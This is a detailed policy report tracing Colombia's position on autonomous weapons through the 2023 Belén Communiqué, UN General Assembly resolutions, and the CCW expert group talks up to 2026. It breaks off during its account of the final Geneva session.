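# Colombia's position on autonomous weapons: the Belén Communiqué and support for a binding treaty

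## From the first Geneva talks to the Belén Communiqué, 2013 to 2023

Colombia supports a legally binding international treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It has mostly argued for this jointly with other states. In February 2023 it joined other Latin American and Caribbean states in calling for such a treaty in the Belén Communiqué, and later that year the UN General Assembly voted on the issue. Colombia has made fewer and shorter statements in its own name, the earliest in 2015.

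### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN documents use the name lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS; campaigners prefer "killer robots". *Posición del CICR sobre los sistemas de armas autónomos*, a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that the weapon attacks when its sensors detect something in its surroundings that fits a generalised target profile. The person who launched the weapon has not chosen that specific target and may not know when or where it will strike.

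An armed drone is remote-controlled if an operator watches a video feed and decides to fire, and autonomous if the operator sends it to patrol a road and it fires at whatever its software classes as an enemy truck. *Regulating autonomous weapons* (Orr, 2023) warned that a software update could turn one into the other. It is unsettled whether autonomous weapons have been used in war. The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* reported one case that the UN had documented, involving Turkish drones in Libya in 2020. But according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), the UN and the Red Cross had still not confirmed any battlefield use by August 2026.

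States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty in force since 1983. The Arms Control Association counted 125 member states in 2022. In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which any interested state may attend. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. In December 2021, UNA-UK, the British United Nations association, reported that most states in the GGE wanted to negotiate a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that its members must follow. A small group that included Britain, India, Russia and the United States used the consensus rule to stop them.

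Many supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach that would prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ICRC (2026) would prohibit only those with unpredictable effects and those that target people. Orr said the rest should face strict limits, such as being used only against military objects like tanks, away from civilians, and with a human supervisor able to switch the weapon off. Many states want the law to require "meaningful human control" over the use of force, partly to protect international humanitarian law, under which fighters must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. States have not agreed on how much control is meaningful.

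### Colombia and the call for a ban

When governments first debated these weapons at the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013, Argentina read a statement for the Group of Latin American and Caribbean Countries, to which Colombia belongs. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) lists reprisals and terrorism among the group's concerns. Colombia first spoke for itself at an informal CCW meeting on 17 April 2015, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020). Its delegation called for multilateral regulation, with humans in control at all times, "so that no machine makes life or death decisions", but did not yet ask for a ban.

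Colombia's language hardened in December 2016 at the CCW's Fifth Review Conference, a periodic meeting that can set new mandates. It called the weapons "unethical, and a military and legal threat". Over the same two days, the campaign added Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Venezuela to its list of states that wanted a ban. It did not add Colombia, presumably because it heard Colombia condemn the weapons but not call for a ban. Two months later, in Bogotá, President Juan Manuel Santos endorsed a declaration by Nobel Peace laureates calling for one. Santos was both a laureate and the sitting president, so his endorsement was more than a private opinion, but it was not a position that Colombia took in a negotiation.

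The campaign dates Colombia's call for a ban to 13 April 2018, the last day of that spring's GGE meeting. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, wrote that Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti had expressed support for a ban in national statements that week, which brought the list of supporters to 26 states. The list had grown to 30 by 2020. Human Rights Watch describes the same Colombian statement slightly differently, as a call for a new treaty "to retain meaningful human control over the use of force". Both accounts paraphrase the statement without quoting a request for a prohibition, so Colombia may not have made one explicitly.

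The two accounts are not independent, either, because Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign and employed Mary Wareham, who wrote the campaign's report. The campaign also defined a ban broadly. On the first day of the April meeting, Human Rights Watch (2018) explained that for the campaign a requirement of meaningful human control "is the same thing as a prohibition". A state could therefore get onto the list by calling for a treaty that secured human control. China was listed even though it told the campaign that it opposed only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production.

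Still, the list was not arbitrary. In May 2018 the campaign published a separate, longer list of 32 states that wanted new international law of some kind. Colombia was on both lists, while South Africa and the Philippines were only on the longer one. The campaign evidently saw a difference between Colombia's statement and theirs, most likely that Colombia did endorse a prohibition on weapons outside human control.

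Colombia returned to the subject in August 2018. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists a Colombian speaker on 29 August, in the debate on what to do about the weapons, and again on 31 August, when delegates were arguing over the revised report. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty* names Colombia among the states that asked for a pre-emptive ban treaty at that meeting, though this account is again a paraphrase. Iván Duque had succeeded Santos as president three weeks earlier, so Colombia evidently kept its position under the new government.

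Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument on human control; Colombia was not a co-sponsor. Acheson (2018) reported in *New law needed now* that the vast majority of countries wanted negotiations the following year, but that Russia and the United States had said they would reject both negotiations and the milder political declaration that France and Germany had suggested. The meeting ended at 1:15 on a Saturday morning with only a recommendation to keep talking.

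### From a ban to two tiers

The documents support only part of the claim that Colombia wanted a ban in 2018 and had come to accept the two-tier approach by 2023.

The earliest text that both names Colombia and describes the two-tier approach is the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which Austria delivered for 70 states on 21 October 2022 to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The states pointed to growing convergence on this approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law and regulate other types. They also wanted humans to remain accountable for decisions on the use of force.

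The joint statement is weak evidence of Colombia's position, though, because Britain and the United States were among the 70 states that joined it, and neither wanted a treaty. *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* (2022), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for the treaty, explains that the drafters made this possible by leaving open whether the outcome had to be a legal instrument. Colombia had already called for a treaty in 2018, so its own position went further than the joint statement on that point.

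The two-tier formula also predated the supposed change of mind. In March 2018, two weeks before Colombia called for a ban, Venezuela submitted a working paper for the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 125 states that included Colombia. The movement wanted a "legally binding international instrument stipulating prohibitions and regulations". The paper shows that a state could belong to a group with a two-tier position and call for a ban at the same time without anyone remarking on it, though a group text does not prove what Colombia's own diplomats thought.

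The two positions overlap. A ban on weapons without meaningful human control is roughly the upper tier of the two-tier approach, which adds rules for everything below that line. Colombia is not known to have announced a change of policy, or to have set out in its own words before 2023 what the lower-tier rules should contain. The safest account is that Colombia asked for regulation in 2015 and, as the campaign heard it, a ban in 2018, then endorsed a description of both together in October 2022, when Gustavo Petro was president.

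### The conference in Costa Rica

The October statement welcomed a regional conference that Costa Rica was planning. The Costa Rican government convened it on 23 and 24 February 2023 with FUNPADEM, the Foundation for Peace and Democracy, a local non-governmental organisation. Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) gives the venue as Belén de Heredia, just outside San José, though many reports place it in the capital itself. The communiqué is named after Belén.

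Thirteen states from outside the region, including Russia and the United States, attended as observers. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke by video. In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, Spoljaric Egger (2023) asked the delegates for "a strong regional commitment" to negotiate and adopt a treaty, and said it should prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target humans directly.

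Colombia attended the conference, but there is no known record of what its delegation said, who was in it or whether it proposed any wording. By contrast, Andina's *Peru participates in conference on social, humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons* (2023) reported that Peru's foreign ministry had named its two representatives and said what they were there to promote. Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago spoke in favour of taking the issue to other forums, such as the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council.

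Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) reported that 33 Latin American and Caribbean states issued the call and that 29, which it lists by name, took part in the conference. Both figures can be right, with 33 covering every independent state in the region and 29 only those that attended. The four missing from the list are Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Spoljaric Egger also counted 33 endorsements, in an article that appears as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*.

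It is unclear how the four absent states gave their assent. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* more cautiously gives no exact figure. The uncertainty does not affect Colombia, which is on the list of participants and counted in both totals.

### What the states recognised and what they promised

In the communiqué, the states first set out considerations, which create no obligations, and then say what they will do.

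The states begin their considerations by observing that emerging technologies pose concrete challenges to peace and security and raise new questions about the role of humans in war. They say that judging the ethical, legal, humanitarian and security implications requires a holistic understanding of how autonomy affects meaningful human control. They call it "paramount" to keep that control, both to prevent the further dehumanisation of warfare and to ensure that individuals can be held accountable and states responsible.

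*Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, a Just Security article by Wareham and her Human Rights Watch colleague Bonnie Docherty, highlights the communiqué's references to the UN Charter, humanitarian and human rights law, and the Martens Clause. The clause is an old provision of humanitarian law that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Docherty and Wareham put most weight on a passage about "developing and strengthening the international legal framework", because it implies that existing law is not enough. Whether existing law is enough was the main point in dispute in Geneva, where opponents of a treaty argued that states need only apply it.

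In the remaining considerations, the states recall the region's own record: their part in the GGE, the proposal by some of them for a sixth protocol to the CCW, the 70-state statement and the 2014 proclamation of Latin America and the Caribbean as a Zone of Peace.

The promises are shorter. The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons* reports four of them:

1. to work together to promote the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument, "with prohibitions and regulations with regard to autonomy in weapons systems";
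2. to take an active part in advancing common positions that move those negotiations forward;
3. to continue and strengthen cooperation with international organisations, civil society and universities;
4. to keep talking among themselves, with a view to recommendations that they can promote in the CCW and in other multilateral forums.

Only the promise to promote negotiations has much substance. "Prohibitions and regulations" refers to the two-tier approach, but the states did not specify which weapons belong in which tier, even though the president of the ICRC had just suggested an answer. UNA-UK's *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023) takes the phrase to suggest that all 33 would like to outlaw systems that target people. That may be true of many of them, but the phrase alone does not establish it, and nothing else in the communiqué confirms it for Colombia.

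### How much the communiqué was worth

The communiqué is not legally binding, and it sets no deadline and no agreed place for negotiations. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) welcomes it warmly but acknowledges that it contains no specific roadmap.

The Belén conference was the first time a region had met by itself, away from Geneva, to discuss autonomous weapons and had agreed on a common position. The communiqué repeated an existing demand. The Non-Aligned Movement had asked for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations five years earlier, and Colombia had asked for a treaty on its own.

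Article 36 thought this mattered because it made political work outside the CCW normal and brought in Caribbean states that are not members of the CCW and so had little voice in the talks. Docherty and Wareham support negotiating elsewhere by pointing out that states negotiated the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions in processes of their own, and the treaty on the prohibition of nuclear weapons through the General Assembly, where no single government could veto the result. They estimate that such processes have taken 15 months or less.

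All these people were campaigning for a treaty, which may have influenced their judgment. The states at Belén stayed in the CCW. Their communiqué named it and referred to the alternative only as "other multilateral fora". This wording suited Colombia, which had attended all eight CCW meetings on these weapons from 2014 to 2019, because it could keep supporting the Geneva talks while also backing a move to New York. There is no record of which option Colombia preferred in February 2023.

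The Belén Communiqué looks better beside two other statements issued that month. On 16 February the United States put forward a political declaration on the military use of AI, and the Netherlands issued a "call to action" after a conference in The Hague. Both were about responsible use, and only the communiqué called for new law. Docherty and Wareham judged it by far the strongest of the three for that reason.

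### The regional texts that followed

On 25 March 2023, the heads of state and government of the Ibero-American countries, which include Spain, Portugal and most of Latin America, met in Santo Domingo and adopted the Cumbre Iberoamericana's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023). Colombia is a member, and the leaders issued the communiqué collectively. They said they were echoing the Belén Communiqué, and much of the wording is the same.

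The leaders in Santo Domingo made small changes to the Belén text. They dropped the word "urgent" from the passage on promoting the negotiation of a treaty, but added human rights law to the rules that a treaty should uphold. They also widened the passage on accountability to cover non-state armed groups and the rights of victims. Colombia has been fighting such groups for decades and would have had an obvious interest in the addition, but there is no evidence that it asked for it.

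The evidence from the Organization of American States (OAS), to which Colombia also belongs, is less clear. Orr counted a resolution of the OAS General Assembly among the year's advances on autonomous weapons but did not give its number. The most likely match among the texts that the OAS (2023) adopted that June is resolution 3009, on hemispheric security. If so, autonomous weapons were only one item in a resolution of about fourteen pages, which would make it weak evidence of Colombia's position.

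Orr also mentioned texts from the Central American Integration System and the Central American Parliament, and in September the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted its own declaration. Colombia is not a member of any of these bodies. The CARICOM declaration is much more specific than the communiqués from Belén and Santo Domingo about what a treaty should contain. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, the Caribbean states wanted a treaty that prohibits unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons able to use force without meaningful human control, prohibits those that apply force against persons, and regulates the others.

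## Colombia's votes and statements in the UN General Assembly, 2023 to 2026

Eight months after the Belén conference, the UN General Assembly took up the issue of autonomous weapons, and it has considered a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems every autumn since. Every member state has a vote and no single government can block a resolution, but the resolutions are not legally binding. Member states vote on each draft in the First Committee and again in the full Assembly, usually in December.

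Colombia voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and very probably in 2025. Its vote in 2026 and its role in sponsoring the resolutions are uncertain.

| Year | Resolution | First Committee, in favour | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) | Colombia's vote in the Assembly | Colombia as co-sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164 | 152–4–11 | Yes | Not established |
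| 2024 | 79/62 | 161 | 166–3–15 | Yes | Not listed |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156 | 164–6–7 | Probably yes | Probable, not confirmed |
| 2026 | Fourth resolution | 163 | Not established | Not established | Not established |

### What the Assembly asked for

In the first resolution, 78/241, the Assembly asked for little more than a report. The Secretary-General was to collect governments' views on the problems that autonomous weapons raise and on the role of humans in the use of force, and to invite contributions from the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry. The resolution did not call for negotiations on a treaty, but Human Rights Watch (2024) urged the countries that had voted for it to promote them.

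The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) lists Colombia among the 152 states in favour. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. Stop Killer Robots reported 164 votes in favour in the earlier committee vote. The total probably fell because 26 states did not vote in the Assembly.

A year later, in resolution 79/62, the Assembly called for open informal consultations, which took place in New York in May 2025. The Stop Killer Robots campaign complained that a few highly militarised states had insisted on narrowing the text's scope, and described the result as modest.

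The committee approved it on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, as Human Rights Watch (2024) reported. On 2 December the Assembly adopted it by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Colombia again voted yes, and Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). India switched from voting no to abstaining, while Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine switched from voting yes to abstaining.

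In Resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly returned the matter to Geneva, calling on the members of the CCW to work towards completing the elements of an instrument that the GGE was already drafting, "with a view to future negotiations" (full text in *Report of the First Committee*, 2025). The phrase points towards a treaty, but it sets no date, and "instrument" does not have to mean a binding one. In the preamble, the Assembly noted but did not endorse the Secretary-General's calls for a binding treaty that follows the two-tier approach.

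The committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, on 6 November 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The Assembly then voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, on 1 December.

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that a fourth resolution won 163 votes in autumn 2026. This is most likely the committee's count, because the campaign's headlines in earlier years used the committee's figure. The total does not show whether Colombia, which had changed government earlier that year, was among the 163.

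### Whether Colombia co-sponsored the 2025 text

Sponsoring a resolution shows stronger support than voting for it, because sponsors put their names to the text and ask others to support it. Costa Rica was in the core group behind the 2023 resolution. Stop Killer Robots published a list of 2024 co-sponsors that does not include Colombia.

Sources conflict on whether Colombia co-sponsored the 2025 draft resolution. A reposted campaign page names it as a co-sponsor. However, the UN General Assembly's *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2025), the draft submitted on 14 October, does not list Colombia among the 21 states that submitted it, which include Brazil, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico and Venezuela.

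That absence is weak evidence, because governments can add their names later and Colombia often does. According to the UN General Assembly's list of sponsors and votes, Colombia became an additional co-sponsor of two other texts in the same session, a South African one on the ethics of nuclear weapons and a West African one on small arms.

The UN library's catalogue names Colombia among 12 additional sponsors of resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), but somebody most likely attached this note to the wrong resolution. The 12 include China and Russia, and Russia had voted against both earlier resolutions. The note also refers to the Assembly's 51st meeting, whereas the Assembly adopted the resolution at its 52nd.

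The campaign page is the only source for Colombia's co-sponsorship. The claim is plausible, and if it is correct, Colombia almost certainly voted yes as well. The catalogue entry gives only the vote totals, so it doesn't show how Colombia voted.

### What a yes vote shows

Britain and the United States voted yes in both 2023 and 2024, although neither wanted a treaty. Colombia's votes therefore do not show whether it wanted a treaty, did not want one, or had no firm view.

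Colombia voted with most of its region. Of the 33 Latin American and Caribbean states, 27 voted yes in 2023 and 30 in 2024, and most of the others did not vote. Nicaragua, which the organisers of the Belén conference had counted among the states behind the communiqué, abstained in 2024, so Colombia's yes vote shows at least that it did not back away from the subject as Nicaragua did.

A statement in favor of a treaty is much better evidence of Colombia's support for one. Colombia has signed joint statements of this kind since 2023, but ones it made alone are harder to find.

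### Two joint replies to the Secretary-General

In July 2024, UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (A/79/88), a report of the views he had collected. Argentina, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico each sent an individual reply. Colombia sent none but is named on two joint replies, both dated 24 May 2024.

One of them is simply the communiqué that the Ibero-American leaders had adopted in Santo Domingo in March 2023, resubmitted for 22 governments. (The UN's English version has the leaders promoting "urgent" negotiation of a treaty, a word missing from the text that the summit published.)

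The other reply is far more specific. It comes from 16 states that wanted to add a sixth protocol, in effect a new treaty, to the CCW. Thirteen of them had submitted a draft in July 2022 and revised it in May 2023. Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic joined later, so Colombia endorsed a text that others had written.

The group would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control, among them weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict, explain or trace. The ban would reach well beyond use on the battlefield, to design, development, production, possession and transfer. For the remaining weapons the group wanted these rules:

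- humans must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off;
- they must be able to limit the types of target, and the duration, area and scale of an attack;
- the weapon must undergo rigorous testing, with limits on the complexity of its data processing so that people can still understand it.

The group also defined meaningful human control: a person must be able to judge, morally and legally, whether the effects of an attack are acceptable, and must be responsible for those effects. This leaves open questions such as how much time and information the person needs, but it is more than the Belén Communiqué offered. Unlike the ICRC, the group did not name weapons that target people as a separate category to prohibit.

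The 16 states called for treaty negotiations to begin "as soon as possible". Their joint reply is the most detailed text bearing Colombia's name from these years, and it carries more weight than any of the votes. States were apparently not listed automatically, since Argentina and Uruguay had helped write the draft protocol but neither is named at the head of the reply. Argentina's separate reply suggested that regulation should also include non-binding political declarations and codes of conduct.

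### Colombia in its own name

*Intervención de la Embajadora Leonor Zalabata en el Debate General* (Zalabata, 2025) is the source for Colombia's own words in this period. Zalabata, Colombia's ambassador to the UN in New York, gave the speech on 7 April 2025 to the Disarmament Commission, a UN body in which all member states discuss disarmament. She spent most of her five minutes on nuclear weapons.

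Zalabata said that autonomy in weapons must strictly comply with international humanitarian law, human rights law and international criminal law. She invoked the principle of meaningful human control throughout a weapon's life cycle and supported international standards to guarantee transparency, verifiability and robust oversight. She also urged states to do more to keep advanced technologies away from non-state actors.

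She did not ask for a prohibition or a treaty. International standards can be binding or voluntary, and she did not say which she meant. The subject took up only a few sentences of a general speech, so the omission should not be read as a retreat, but the speech is also not evidence that Colombia was still pressing for a treaty in 2025.

On international criminal law, Zalabata went further than that autumn's resolution. The October draft had affirmed that this body of law, under which courts try individuals for war crimes, applies to autonomous weapons. The sponsors dropped the reference before the committee voted, and the adopted resolution mentions only the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law.

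The consultations that the Assembly had called for took place in New York on 12 and 13 May, five weeks after the speech. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists one Colombian intervention, on the first day, after a briefing by Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE. Colombia spoke third, after a group of states and the European Union. There is no known text of its statement.

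Colombia does not appear on the speakers' lists for the sessions on law, humanitarian effects, security, technology and ethics. It also did not speak in the session on regional conferences, the natural place to bring up Belén, although Chile and Costa Rica did. El Salvador, a smaller country that had signed many of the same texts, took part in five of the debates. So Colombia was present and interested, but it was not one of the Latin American states that led the discussion.

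No text of a Colombian speech on autonomous weapons in the First Committee from 2023 to 2026 has been found. A speech from late 2026 would matter most, because a new government had taken over by then and the committee was voting just before the conference in Geneva.

### The Assembly or the CCW

A dispute over where states should negotiate lay behind the resolutions. The first argument for the Assembly is that the consensus rule in Geneva has let a few governments block a treaty. Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* found that many governments, in replies collected by the Secretary-General, had expressed frustration with the lack of progress in Geneva.

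The Assembly also includes countries that have not joined the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reported that officials from 96 countries attended the New York consultations, at least two dozen of which had not joined. The Assembly can also discuss how police might use autonomous weapons and how the weapons affect human rights, while the CCW has concentrated on armed conflict. Guterres, who wanted a treaty by 2026, recommended that the Assembly continue its work because of its near-universal membership and wide scope, but he also pressed the members of the CCW to finish theirs.

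Opponents answer that the Assembly is duplicating the Geneva talks and may damage them. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) records Russia's objection that the first resolution would undermine the CCW's work. China argued in its reply to the Secretary-General that hastily starting again elsewhere could widen differences between countries and undo what they had already agreed.

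The charge that the General Assembly's resolutions duplicate the CCW's work is not very accurate. In 2023, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* praised the "ongoing and valuable work" of the GGE, and in 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW's members to complete the text. The charge would be more accurate if the Assembly were negotiating a treaty in New York, but it has not started to do so.

The worry about the main military powers is harder to dismiss. Argentina, which was open to discussion elsewhere, noted that the CCW includes the states with the most advanced technology. A majority in the Assembly can adopt a treaty but cannot make Russia or the United States join, and without them the treaty would not bind some of the most likely users of these weapons. Supporters can reply that such a treaty might still set a standard that states outside it find hard to ignore, and that requiring consensus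 lets those same powers block any treaty.

In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) advised governments to declare in the First Committee that autumn that they intended to start negotiations urgently, and then to support a mandate for a new protocol at the CCW's Review Conference. The conference ended in November with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This leaves supporters of a treaty with a harder choice between the two forums.

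Colombia has not said in any known statement which forum it prefers. The protocol it endorsed would belong to the CCW, and the group of 16 addressed its appeal to the CCW's members. The Ibero-American text, like the Belén Communiqué, mentions the CCW and other multilateral forums together. Colombia also voted for the first two resolutions and took part in the New York consultations. This record is equally consistent with wanting a treaty from whichever body can produce one and with preferring the CCW but seeing no harm in a debate in New York.

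## Colombia in the Geneva talks and the conference of November 2026

On 8 September 2026, Colombia's delegation in Geneva asked, in its own name, for a mandate to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons within the CCW. Until then, Colombia had mostly backed texts that other states had written. The request shows where it wanted states to negotiate a treaty, which its votes in New York do not. Ten weeks later, the CCW's members settled for less than Colombia had asked for.

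### Draft Protocol VI and the new mandate

Colombia did not sponsor *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), the proposal by Argentina and ten other states for a sixth protocol to the CCW. It later endorsed the group's prohibitions and rules in the joint reply of May 2024.

The draft was one of several proposals. UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies* (2023), a comparison by the UN's disarmament research institute, also covers papers from seven European states, China and Russia. The United States and several allies submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). They too proposed prohibitions, but only ones derived from existing humanitarian law, so even opponents of a treaty could agree that some autonomous weapons would be illegal.

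Colombia took part in the 2023 GGE, according to a draft report by the GGE on LAWS (2023). At the annual meeting of CCW members that November, Russia wanted observers such as the ICRC and campaign groups to speak only in informal sessions. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* lists Colombia among 22 states that defended the established practice of letting observers speak. The United States also defended it, so Colombia's position on observers does not indicate its view of a treaty.

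The same meeting gave the GGE its mandate for 2024 to 2026, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This wording left open whether the instrument would be binding, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same text. This was the GGE's first three-year mandate, according to the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing by the group's chair. The members had hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025, but it needed all three years.

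### What the rolling text contained

The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into a single draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so delegates called it the rolling text. The 18 December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five parts.

The first part, which delegates called a "characterisation", defines a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system counts even if a person has set the type of target it looks for or uses it only to destroy objects. The second part affirms that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and places duties on states and people, not on machines.

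The third part contains the prohibitions. States may not:

- use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law;
- use them if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as that law requires;
- direct them at civilians or civilian objects.

States must also not make, stockpile or transfer weapons that they could not use lawfully, though they may keep a minimum for training and for developing countermeasures. Most of this restates existing law, which already forbids armies to use any indiscriminate weapon. Even the second prohibition, which fits autonomous weapons most closely, applies the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

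The rules on human control, also in the third part, go into more practical detail. The drafters' term is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and they listed ways for states to secure it:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses whether an attack is legal;
- limit the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself;
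- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, for instance through machine learning while it is in use;
- make sure that people can switch it off in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The drafters wrote that states "should" take these measures, a weaker word than they used for the prohibitions.

The fourth part covers precautions throughout the weapon's life, including legal reviews, realistic testing, and measures against biased data and operators' overreliance on the machine. The fifth part, on accountability, says that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. States must investigate possible violations of the law and should give operators training and controls they can understand.

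The rolling text was weaker than what Colombia had endorsed in 2024. The Protocol VI group considered a lack of meaningful human control itself a ground for a ban, whereas in the rolling text control is only a means of complying with humanitarian law. The text was also weaker than the group's proposals on predictability and traceability. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants at a consultation in January 2026 complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing from the December version.

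### Colombia's support for the text

Colombia still accepted the rolling text as a starting point. In September 2025 Brazil read out the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) for 39 CCW members, including Colombia, and three observer states. These states called the text at that stage a sufficient basis for negotiations and welcomed its two-tier structure. They said they were ready to negotiate within the CCW and could settle any questions still open when the mandate ended in those negotiations.

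The 42 states did not say that the instrument had to be legally binding. Even so, their statement is better evidence than the 70-state statement of 2022, because Britain and the United States did not join this time. France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan joined.

In November the supporters resubmitted the statement as a working paper, now supported by 44 states. *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025) lists Colombia among them. The meeting that received the paper lasted 31 minutes, and delegates skipped the general debate.

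Colombia also spoke on its own behalf at the GGE's session of March 2026. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, counted 49 countries that took the floor and listed Colombia among those that spoke at least five times. Colombia was near the bottom of that group, well behind Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil, which each spoke at least ten times. No text of Colombia's interventions is known, so it is unclear which clauses it wanted to change.

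At the final session, which began on 31 August, Brazil delivered an updated joint statement for 47 countries. Colombia's signature is unconfirmed but likely, since it had joined both earlier versions and separately asked for negotiations a few days later. By then Automated Decision Research counted 76 states in favour of negotiations based on the text. Seventy of them were members of the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

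### Whether existing law is enough

Russia stated the opposing case most plainly, at a meeting on 8 September 2026 to prepare the Review Conference. Its delegate said that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence and that there was no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. Russia also expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm done in war. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it. The source for these statements is an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in which the chair identifies the speakers.

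The claim that autonomous weapons can reduce harm may be true of some of them. That is a reason to permit those weapons, as the two-tier approach would, but it does not show that states can manage without common rules for them.

*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States delegation refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. "Control" suggests some continuing power over a weapon after launch, whereas a commander can exercise judgement and care beforehand and have no power over it afterwards. Many delegations rejected the American wording as too weak to protect civilians. The United States later gave way in part, and in September it praised the final report's paragraphs on "control and human judgment". It still wanted the next round of talks to work out how existing rules apply.

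Supporters of a treaty responded in several ways. Pakistan argued that delegates should ask whether a safeguard meets the dangers of this century, not whether it already appears in humanitarian law. According to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Belgium said at the closing meeting on 6 March that commanders want a clear framework because they will have to answer for these weapons if something goes wrong. It said manufacturers want one for the same reason. Austria worried that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way.

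Türkiye, which opposes a treaty, inadvertently gave Austria's worry some support. On 4 September it told the GGE that where the report says states "must" do something, each state is bound only as far as its own obligations go, according to another United Nations transcript. It pointed out that it has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules protecting civilians. If states' obligations already differ, relying on existing law would hold their armies to different rules.

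A new protocol would have the same weakness if the main military powers stayed out. Singapore said on 8 September that such a treaty would "hardly be considered effective", even though many states regard binding rules as the gold standard. Singapore's objection is harder to answer than Russia's because Singapore also hopes for binding rules and doubts only the timing.

### What the final session removed

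The chair's draft of the final report, which included the latest rolling text, was circulated to delegations on 7 July, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a strong and sufficient basis for a treaty. The draft restored requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability but removed the limit to military objects.

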